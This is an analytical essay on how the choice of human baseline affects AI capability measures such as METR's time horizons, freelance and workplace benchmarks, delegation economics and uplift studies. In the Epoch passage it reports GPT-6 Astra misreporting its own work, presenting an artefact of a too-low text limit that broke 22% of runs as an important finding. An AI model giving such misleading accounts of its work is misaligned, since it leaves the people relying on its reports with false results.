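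These studies show that a project's history can help an agent and that using it well is a separate skill. They don't measure how much of a maintainer's advantage the agent gains, which is what Albanie's prediction was about. He asked for a study comparing the time people spend on onboarding with the time they spend on the task. METR could do most of this by repeating its pull-request experiment with current models and issues that take a maintainer a day instead of five minutes. Half of the AI attempts would get only the repository, and the other half would also get the old issues, emails and chat threads.

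## How recruitment, effort and averaging change the human result

Two research groups can both choose "a skilled programmer who is new to the project" as their human baseline and get times that differ by a factor of two or more because they pay participants and handle dropouts differently. For example, one group may pay by the hour and exclude people who give up, while the other pays a fixed fee and includes them.

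In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models, using a checklist they drew up from research on measurement. The checklist covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the gap between people and AI reliably.

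Poor documentation is the easier fault to check. *HumanVQA* audited image benchmarks and found 49 reports with a human baseline. Of these, 47 gave a score, but only one gave the screen resolution and only one gave a time limit. A person with a large monitor and no time limit will find details that someone with a laptop and ten seconds misses, and the score alone doesn't show the conditions under which people took the test.

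Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should state how they recruited people and how the human test differed from the AI test. They must also justify the human figure they choose if it is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model. This rule would apply to TasteVal because it compares a model's average result with the best human attempt.

Researchers also have to define the population before they can decide which results belong in the baseline. Suppose a contractor fails a task because they lack the relevant background knowledge. If the reference human has all that knowledge, as in Barnes's definition of a new hire, the researchers should drop the attempt because they tested the wrong person. If the reference human is a typical software engineer, the failure is a real result, and dropping it makes engineers look better than they are.

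### Why METR counts only successful attempts

METR excludes failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts on the longer tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, and only 286 succeeded, so nearly half are excluded. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

METR wants to know how long people take to reach the target score, and a failed attempt doesn't include that time. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, gives another reason in his January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons: contractors often failed for reasons irrelevant to the length of the task.

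Leaving out failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two contractors finish a task in 60 and 120 minutes, and a third gives up after 180 minutes but would have finished in 240. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 85 minutes. Including the third contractor's 240 minutes would raise it to 120. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post that reanalyses METR's human data, similarly argues that the weaker contractors would presumably have needed longer than the successful ones, so METR's task lengths are too short for its average contractor.

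Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has died, offers a partial solution. It would count the third contractor's attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. Kwa accepts that this would increase METR's task lengths. It would also lengthen AI time horizons, because each task an AI system completes would represent more human work.

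How well the correction works depends on why people stopped. A computer fault is as likely to interrupt a fast worker as a slow one, so survival analysis can allow for it. If people quit because they can tell they will be slow, the standard methods correct too little. If a contractor lacked the right expertise, even unlimited extra time might not have helped.

Failures also make the data less reliable, because METR has to estimate the length of any task that nobody completes. The hardest tasks are the most likely to need an estimate. According to METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions, about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, while 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4.

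### What hourly pay and bonuses reward

According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR paid its HCAST contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. A contractor who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all contractors spent on it. The fastest received another bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

These bonuses could make it worthwhile to abandon a long task. Suppose a contractor on $80 an hour is two hours into a task that takes six hours on average. The contractor expects to need five more hours, with a 40% chance of success and no chance of being the fastest. The success bonus would be $240, so staying is worth an expected $96, or about $19 for each remaining hour. A new one-hour task with an 80% chance of success and a 25% chance of the speed bonus is worth an expected $52 on top of the same hourly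 pay. The contractor would therefore earn more by switching, and METR would record a failure on a task the contractor might have finished.

Witkin worries, on the contrary, that the average contractor had a financial reason to work slowly, because they were paid by the hour and only one person per task could win the speed bonus. That is true if the contractor had nothing else to do. If another task was waiting, working slowly on the first took time they could have used to earn a bonus on the second. The 140 contractors attempted only about four tasks each, so it isn't clear which situation was more common.

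The same data could reflect both slow work, which would lengthen the completion times for successful attempts, and early quitting, which would remove some of the longest times. A fixed fee for a finished job, which many freelancers get, would discourage slow work but might make people even less willing to start a task they could fail.

### A human time horizon of an hour and a half

Applying METR's time-horizon formula to the contractors' successes and failures instead of a model's gives a "human time horizon" of about 1.5 hours for people paid to work for up to 8 hours. Taken at face value, this would mean that skilled professionals have only an even chance of completing a 90-minute task.

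METR doesn't endorse this reading of its human results, because the contractors had too little incentive to persevere with long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should use them anyway. METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, but nobody has shown that people succeed half the time on very long tasks of the same kind. The post therefore defines an AI system's time horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as METR's contractors.

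For GPT-5, this point is at 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours. The post also estimates that the contractors succeed 22% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Together with the human time horizon of 1.5 hours, these figures are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately:

| Task length | METR's contractors | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 64% | 79% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 59% |
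| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 15% |

The new measure doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The post is right that the usual comparison is inconsistent. METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, while an AI system needs to succeed only half the time. Comparing success rates for both would be better if the human rates measured what they appear to measure.

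An 8-hour time limit could by itself produce nearly the whole human result on 16-hour tasks. In METR's analysis, individual completion times vary around a task's true length with a standard deviation of 0.78 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 2.2. With that much variation, only 19% of people would finish a 16-hour task within 8 hours, even if all of them would have finished eventually. The same limit would let 81% finish a 4-hour task, but the human curve gives only 37%, so giving up, missing expertise and wrong answers must account for most of the failures there.

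Extrapolating the human curve gives people about a 3% chance of completing month-long tasks, but software engineers complete month-long projects much more often. The post's explanation is that longer tasks on METR's trend might resemble tricky mathematical proofs more than ordinary long projects. That is possible, but results from people who stopped after a day at most would be poor evidence about either kind of task.

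The new measure also becomes unstable when the AI curve is nearly as flat as the human one, because almost parallel lines can cross very far away. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 4.8 hours and a human curve with a slope of 0.535, as in the table, the curves cross at about 8 years if the model's slope is 0.60 and at about 29,000 years if it is 0.57. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports an actual result of this kind, a horizon of more than 840,000 years.

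The measure's author agrees that METR needs better human baselines but argues that the projected date of human-level performance depends on them much less than the time horizon does. The original post used the measured human results and projected that AI would be more reliable than people at every task length by September 2026. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 80% moved that date only to April 2027. Both dates assume a curve that rises to infinity, and the author warns that the evidence for this curve depends heavily on which early models the analysis includes.

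### Errors that average out and errors that don't

METR's main analysis treats each task's length as known exactly. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few successful attempts, and guessed task lengths. Counting the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

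The intervals widened so little because independent errors partly cancel, even though one person often takes twice as long as another. With METR's standard deviation of 0.78, the average of four people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Across 50 such tasks, the typical error in the overall level falls to about 6%.

Averaging over more tasks doesn't reduce an error that all the tasks share. If METR's contractors are all faster than the reference human, testing more of them on more tasks will measure their speed more precisely but won't correct for that difference. A shared error as large as the spread between individuals accounts for the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, though it changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

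The choice of average has a similar but smaller effect. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the estimated task times by about 25%. METR's figure for the spread between attempts implies almost the same difference, with the arithmetic mean of four successful times typically 26% higher. The arithmetic mean is more relevant to a firm that pays for many such jobs by the hour, because it determines the total bill. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person takes.

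Using top engineers as baseliners would shorten the measured task times, while using the arithmetic mean and including failed attempts would lengthen them. These effects could partly cancel out, although nobody knows how much faster top engineers would be.

Noise in the human times can also inflate the strongest models' time horizons. The highest noisy measurements tend to be too high, so many of METR's longest tasks probably take less time than recorded. METR's rough correction for this lowers the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, which would almost cancel the increase from counting failed attempts. Unlike that increase, the correction had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5.

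METR also tried the simpler correction of capping all task lengths at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' time horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some still had time horizons above 8 hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't explain the high results.

### Recruiting people METR knows

Witkin objects mainly to METR's choice of people. METR recruited the HCAST contractors mostly through its employees' professional networks, and had completion times from only about three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that METR can't generalise from so few acquaintances to software engineers, let alone to humans in general. Some of the times for a task may also come from the same person, in which case they aren't independent.

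He is right that METR has no random sample of software engineers. Confidence intervals can't fix that, because they describe only how results would vary between samples from the same pool of people. But he goes too far in claiming that nobody can calculate proper intervals when one person attempts several tasks. Statisticians routinely account for repeated measurements of the same people, provided they know who made each attempt.

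It is less clear whether the recruitment made the times too short or too long. Most of the contractors attended highly ranked universities, and METR's staff probably recommended people they respected, so the contractors may be faster than typical engineers. But METR sometimes gave them work outside their specialty, which would slow them down. Witkin treats it as almost certain that the human times are too long, and his main evidence is that METR's maintainers fixed issues 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did.

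That comparison is a weak argument against METR's use of contractors, because much of the maintainers' advantage came from context, which the new-hire baseline deliberately excludes. It is a better argument against METR's wording, because the caption of the paper's best-known chart describes task length as how long tasks take "human professionals".

METR didn't comment before Witkin's article appeared. The nearest thing to a reply is the note by Kwa, who concedes that skill, failed attempts and the choice of mean all affect the results but doesn't discuss hourly pay or recruitment through employees' networks. Kwa stands by the long-run trend but thinks readers should put much less weight on any single model's time horizon.

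Readers of Transformer, which published the article, made a similar defence in the comments. One argued that the chart clearly contains some information and that critics should predict where the trend will fail. Witkin replied that people should not change their views because of it at all, except perhaps to accept that AI is getting better at software engineering.

This criticism is too pessimistic. The measured time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of more than 20,000-fold. An error of a factor of 2.3, or even 18, could account for only a small part of that. The criticism is stronger against precise claims about one model, such as that it can do five hours of work rather than two.

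Most of the pattern in METR's chart comes from the AI results. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to give each AI system an ability score based mainly on which tasks it passed and failed. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). The AI results are therefore enough to rank the models and show roughly how far apart they are. People's times are still needed to convert the scores into hours, and so to work out how many months the hours take to double.

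The time horizon can be treated as a measure of capability only if a human time means the same thing on every task. Nguyen and Fithian also raise this condition, but they assume it holds and concentrate on other questions. That assumption is generous, because METR's human times are a mixture of contractors' times, staff times, expert estimates and fixed 8-hour ratings.

### Converting a human ratio into months

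If every human time used in a forecast should be *k* times longer, then every AI system's time horizon under METR's formula should be *k* times longer too.

Now suppose time horizons grow exponentially from *h*<sub>0</sub> today, with a doubling time of *D* months. They reach a threshold *H* after

T = D log<sub>2</sub>(H/h<sub>0</sub>)

months. If today's time horizon is really *kh*<sub>0</sub>, the wait becomes

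D log<sub>2</sub>(H/(kh<sub>0</sub>)) = T − D log<sub>2</sub> k.

The threshold therefore arrives *D* log<sub>2</sub> *k* months earlier. If the human times are *k* times too long, it arrives that many months later. The shift is the same for any threshold, whether one month of human work or one year.

The table applies this formula to the ratios above, using the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 and the seven months in METR's original paper:

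| Change to the human baseline | Ratio | Shift with a 3.6-month doubling time | Shift with a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of successful times | 1.25 | 1.2 months earlier | 2.3 months earlier |
| Failed attempts counted | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier | 2.5 to 3.9 months earlier |
| People slower or faster by the spread between individuals | 2.3 | 4.3 months earlier or later | 8.4 months earlier or later |
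| People ten times faster | 10 | 12 months later | 23 months later |

Kwa and colleagues used the same reasoning when they wrote that their forecast would hold even with a tenfold error in the measurements. They expected that in under a decade, AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. With a seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error moves the predicted date by less than two years.

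Faster AI progress makes the choice of human baseline less important for forecasting dates. A tenfold disagreement about human speed now changes a forecast by only a year. The choice is still just as important for judging a system today, because a firm deciding whether to give an AI system a job rated at 8 hours needs to know whether its own staff would take 8 hours or 48 minutes.

### When the conversion fails

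The calculation works only if *k* is the same for tasks of every length. In the earlier example of newcomers and experienced employees, the fixed delay of 80 minutes makes *k* vary with task length, so no single number of months can convert one trend into the other. When the new-hire time horizon is 90 minutes, the experienced-employee time horizon is 10 minutes. The ratio is 9, which corresponds to a lag of about 11 months at the current doubling time. When the new-hire horizon is 12 hours, the experienced-employee horizon is 10 hours 40 minutes, so the ratio is 1.125 and the lag is less than three weeks.

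If the ratio changes steadily with task length, the doubling time changes too. Suppose the correct human time is *ct*<sup>1+a</sup>, where *t* is METR's time and *c* and *a* are constants. A time horizon of *h* then becomes *ch*<sup>1+a</sup>, and a doubling time of *D* becomes *D*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is positive, the human times for METR's longest tasks need the largest proportional increase, and progress is faster than it looks. If *a* is negative, progress is slower than it looks.

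The error could plausibly go in either direction. Witkin suspects that specialists would save little time on very short tasks and a lot on long ones. If they took as long as METR's contractors on a 1-minute task but a third as long on a 16-hour task, *a* would be about −0.16 and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.3 months. The error would go the other way if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If a typical contractor would need the recorded time on a 1-minute task but twice the recorded time on a 16-hour task, the doubling time would fall to 3.3 months.

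Kwa argues that such errors have little effect on the long-run trend because METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. The longest is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a difference of 13.3 doublings. An error that grew from nothing to a factor of 2.3 across that range would add or remove 1.2 doublings, or about 9%. The same error would affect a recent trend more if it were concentrated in that period. Time horizons doubled only 6.3 times between GPT-4o (9 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), so the error would amount to 19% of those doublings.

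The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A given ratio will correspond to fewer months in the future than it does now if growth speeds up, or more if growth slows.

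RE-Bench is another exception. Its tasks have a fixed length of 8 hours, and its pass mark is the contractors' average score. Better contractors would raise the pass mark without changing the length, so some AI attempts that now count as successes would become failures. Multiplying the human times by any factor can't reproduce that effect.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If METR can identify which attempts came from the same person, researchers could compare contractors on the tasks they have in common, then check who attempted the long ones. That would help show whether the doubling time is too long or too short without paying for new attempts.

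## What each baseline implies about automating jobs

An AI system that matches a worker on a task can't necessarily replace that worker. It has to succeed reliably, or somebody has to catch its failures. Running it and checking its work must cost less than paying a person. Somebody also has to do the unwritten parts of the job, such as noticing that a client is unhappy. The choice of human baseline affects how much work the system seems to save and how good its work has to be.

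METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The task times come from people who know little about the project, so an experienced employee may do the same work much faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

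Changing the human baseline would address only the first of these problems. If METR timed maintainers instead of contractors, its tasks would still be software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Longer time horizons also don't reduce human work in proportion. An AI system whose time horizon doubles may need help half as often, but METR expects it to fail in more complex ways that take more labour to fix. If each failure took twice as long to fix, people would spend as much time on repairs as before.

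### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a firm gives every task of a certain type to an AI system first. Somebody checks each result, and a person redoes the failures from scratch. Let *A* be the cost of using the AI, including the time spent writing instructions, *C* the cost of checking, *H* the cost of a person doing the task, and *p* the AI's chance of success. The average cost of a task is then

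A + C + (1 − p)H.

Without the AI, the task costs *H*. Delegating is therefore cheaper when

A + C < pH.

The human work that a firm can expect to avoid by using AI depends on whose work the AI replaces. In METR's pull-request experiment, a maintainer needed 5 minutes for a fix that took a contractor 81 minutes. Suppose the AI costs almost nothing and has a 50% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. Delegating the fix then saves the maintainer an average of 2.5 minutes, less than the 3.5 minutes needed to check the result. It saves the contractor an average of 40.5 minutes, far more than the 8 minutes needed for the check. The maintainer breaks even at a success rate of 70% and the contractor at about 10%.

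A 50% success rate has no special importance for a firm, even though METR's main measure uses it. In the earlier example, an agent with a 2-hour time horizon had a 20% chance of completing a 10-hour task. Trying the agent first saves an average of 2 hours, so it is worthwhile if the instructions, computing and checking cost less than 2 hours of labor. But the 10 hours is how long a newcomer would take. If the firm's own staff would need only 3 hours, the agent's chance is still 20%, but the average saving falls to 36 minutes. The new-hire baseline therefore helps predict the agent's chance of success, *p*, but the firm has to find out how long its own staff or suppliers would take, *H*.

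The rule assumes that failed work is worthless, which is often too pessimistic, because a person may be able to repair it faster than start again. It also assumes that the check catches every mistake. In the contractor example, suppose one failure in ten gets past the check and costs *L* to fix later. Delegating is then worthwhile only if *L* is less than the cost of about 12 hours of work. It may be safe to assume this for a bug that stops a graph from saving, but not for a bug in a billing system.

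Even when delegating is worthwhile, people still have work to do. In the contractor example, checking and redoing take an average of 48.5 minutes per task, or 60% of the original time. The firm might employ fewer people, but it would still need some.

To do so, it would have to skip the check and accept the failures, which is cheaper only when

A + (1 − p)L < H.

If the AI costs almost nothing and a failure costs ten times as much as the work itself, the AI has to succeed more than 90% of the time to save money. If a failure costs a hundred times as much, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The agent with a 2-hour time horizon would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about half a minute.

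### Code that passes its tests

The value of *p* depends on how the AI's success is judged. METR usually scores AI agents' work with a program, but it has found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests by recent agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

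If an agent passes the tests on 80% of issues and half of those solutions are acceptable, its real success rate is 40%. Maintainers can skip the 20% that fail, but somebody has to review every fix that passes, because the tests don't show which half is acceptable.

This standard is demanding because the agent has to satisfy people who know the project well. Human newcomers, including METR's contractors, don't always satisfy them either. A human contributor would normally get comments and try again, whereas METR cautions that its result applies to agents that get no further human feedback. An agent that fixes its mistakes after one round of comments could be worth using even if half its first attempts are unacceptable, although writing those comments adds to the time spent checking its work.

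### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI could take over entire freelance projects. It covers 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Most came from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers samples of their past work along with the client's brief and files. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

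Graders count the AI's work as a success if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people grade each project independently, and the majority decides. A grading takes 11.4 minutes on average. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the AI's work fails.

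In 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic. Across the systems tested, 36% of the work was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos were 8 seconds long when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

By mid-2026 the best result had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newer systems also ran with better supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out, so the models may not account for all of the increase. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

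The human baseline here is a group of experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The researchers kept only projects that the freelancer had completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. No second group of freelancers tried the same briefs. Some would presumably have failed, and a client who hires a stranger online takes that risk. The AI's 15.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how often it can stand in for a freelancer who does the job well, but it understates how the AI compares with whichever freelancer a client happens to hire.

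Under the delegation rule, a success rate of 15.8% is worth little to a client who can't tell which projects will succeed. On a $200 project, it saves an average of about $32, which has to cover the AI, writing the instructions and checking the work. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. Actual spending was sometimes lower, but a client who tried Fable 5 on every $200 project could easily lose money.

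A client who knows what AI is good at can do much better. In the original study, AI systems did well on some audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. If the success rate on charts were 60%, trying the AI first on a $200 chart would save an average of $120.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called "autoflation", which is the fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when each goes to the cheapest method that produces acceptable work. It doesn't count what the client spends on failed attempts or on checking, so it overstates what a client could save in practice. To save that much, the client would have to know in advance which projects the AI would complete.

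Automated checking isn't yet a good way to cut these costs. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, people rejected about two thirds of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the model's file.

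The success rates don't fall as projects get longer, and even seem to rise slightly. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't work for this mix of projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time a freelancer needs still helps estimate what a project would cost without AI, but it is a poor predictor of whether the AI will succeed.

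### Would a worker call it good enough?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech got much higher success rates in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by asking a different question about different work. They started with the tasks in O\*NET, the US database of jobs, and kept those that involve text and on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected data on 6,648 of these, using about 12,000 specific examples. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings of the answers.

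The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by what a hypothetical manager would think of it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

The average-worker baseline here is the rater's idea of an average worker, since raters did not see an actual worker's answer beside the AI's. Raters who imagine an excellent colleague will judge the AI too harshly, and those who remember a bad one will judge it too leniently. The method can cover thousands of tasks across nearly every occupation, because asking people to rate short answers costs far less than paying them to complete the tasks.

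Counting scores of 7 or above as successes, leading models improved from a 60% success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030, or 85 to 96% at the quality of an average worker. They assume that progress continues at its recent pace, which they regard as a particularly fast scenario. The choice between "good enough" and "average" changes the projection by only one to three percentage points, compared with ten in the original results.

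Task length also mattered little. The AI's success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. This decline is about a quarter as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues get from METR's data. They interpret this as a "rising tide", in which AI gets better at short and long tasks together, instead of a "crashing wave", in which it suddenly takes over tasks of a certain length.

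Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task leading models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. This doubling time is easy to misread because the curve is flat. Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a model that improved by about 2 points doubled the length of task it could complete. The doubling time therefore corresponds to a gain of roughly 9 points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

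The flatness may come partly from how the survey presents the work. The prompt had to contain all the relevant information, and models could write no more than 700 words. If a real task takes three days because an employee has to collect figures from five departments, a prompt that already contains those figures leaves out most of the work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that integrating such information may be difficult or expensive in practice.

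Under the delegation rule, a 70% success rate on a 90-minute task saves an average of 63 minutes. Reading 700 words takes a few minutes, so delegating is an obvious choice if the information is already in a single document. It is no longer an obvious choice if somebody has to spend an hour finding the information and writing it down.

### Why the same model gets 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The human baseline can't explain much of this gap, because both tests compare the AI's work with the finished work of one experienced professional and count equal quality as a success for the AI.

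GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test very different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Many Remote Labor Index projects require 3D modelling, animation or other graphical software, which is much harder for models to use. A fair comparison of the two standards would apply both to the same work, which neither study does.

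The question graders are asked may explain some of the rest. GDPval graders judge whose work is better, but even the better of two reports may be one that no client would pay for. A win rate also counts a report slightly worse than the expert's and one with invented figures as equal losses, although the first would be usable.

Employers can avoid some of these problems by holding AI to the standard they set for their own staff. The research group Epoch AI did this with its regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

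In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the report might well have believed it, so checking it properly would have meant going through the experiment itself. Newer models haven't changed the overall result. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees, nor did four others.

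| Test | Human side of the comparison | What graders decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert's finished work | Whose work is better | GPT-5.5: 84.9%, counting ties as wins |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | A freelancer's finished work | Whether a client would accept the AI's work instead | GPT-5.5: 6.3%; Fable 5: 15.8% |
| MIT survey (Mertens and colleagues) | The rater's idea of a manager's standards | Whether the answer is usable without edits | Leading models in 2025: over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
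| Epoch's own work (Hong and colleagues) | The standard for Epoch's employees | Which requirements the work meets | Best models: 65% of requirements, no task acceptable as submitted |

A score of 65% on Epoch's tasks doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the jobs at Epoch. The unmet requirements may be the hardest ones, and a report can meet most of its requirements and still contain a fatal mistake. Automation can still happen one task at a time. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

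Even perfect scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI could replace the people who do the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on all three rise, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show whether AI can automate a whole digital profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so it doesn't test most of what project managers do.

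Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change instead of disappearing, with AI doing some tasks and people keeping the rest. If AI takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work may require more expertise and pay better. If it takes over the difficult part, more people can do what is left, so wages may fall.

### A person using AI as the baseline

The worker whom an AI system might replace probably uses AI too, so *H* in the delegation rule should be the time a person with AI tools would take. If such tools halved the contractor's 81 minutes, a system with a 50% chance of success would save about 20 minutes per task before checking, instead of 40. Delegating would still save time if the check took 8 minutes, but no longer if it took 25.

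AI can also outperform an unaided person long before it makes that person useless. According to *Cyborg evals*, an essay proposing tests of people who work with AI, chess computers were better than the best humans by 2005, but a human and a computer together were better than a computer alone until at least 2007. The value of human help between 2010 and 2017 is disputed, and people have added nothing since. An employer whose AI is at the stage chess computers had reached in 2006 would be wrong to dismiss staff just because the AI can outperform them.

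*AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. It argues that such tests would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them. The tests could also be harder and more realistic, and could show directly whether people find a system helpful and can understand what it does.

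Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests of AI working alone reward confident answers and neglect skills such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They cite work showing that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. A firm that chose its software by accuracy alone could therefore get worse results.

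The argument about incentives seems weaker. A developer may aim for high scores on a public test, but it also wants customers, and many customers want to spend less on wages. Those customers would test whether AI can work alone even if researchers stopped doing so. The argument about usefulness doesn't depend on these incentives, because if people will use a system at work, somebody should find out how well they work with it.

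Researchers have mixed the two approaches, sometimes without much discussion. METR barred AI tools on HCAST but allowed them on RE-Bench. TasteVal's experts had to design experiments without AI, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all their code, so their results partly measure people working with AI. This is sensible for a test of research judgement, but it doesn't show how long the experts would have taken to do everything themselves.

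METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, also compared people using different AI models. Researchers randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

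The pilot covered only one task, so the speed-up could be quite different on others. It also doesn't show how much the people contributed. Fable 5 might have reached the same result alone, in which case the participants contributed little. But if it would have got stuck without them, the speed-up is good news for their job prospects.

### Why unaided people are still useful

A baseline of people with AI changes whenever the AI does. Suppose a task takes an unaided person 16 hours, a person with last year's model 8 hours, and a person with this year's model 4 hours. The speed-up is twofold each year relative to the year before, but fourfold in total relative to the unaided person. Researchers could multiply the yearly figures to get the total, but the errors would multiply too. If each yearly comparison overstated the speed-up by 20%, the total after five years would be overstated by a factor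 of about 2.5.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using unaided human time as a fixed unit. Researchers would estimate how long a task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, then measure how long it takes someone with the latest AI. With 50 tasks that take an hour each, testing a new model would cost around $10,000. The method's weakness is that the estimates of unaided time could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the same error would apply to every model, so models could still be compared with each other.

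Measuring how long people take to do tasks without AI has become difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR had this problem when it tried to repeat a study of experienced open-source developers. In the original study, in early 2025, AI tools made developers about 20% slower. When the second study began that August, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. The developers who expect AI to help them most are the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate how much it speeds people up.

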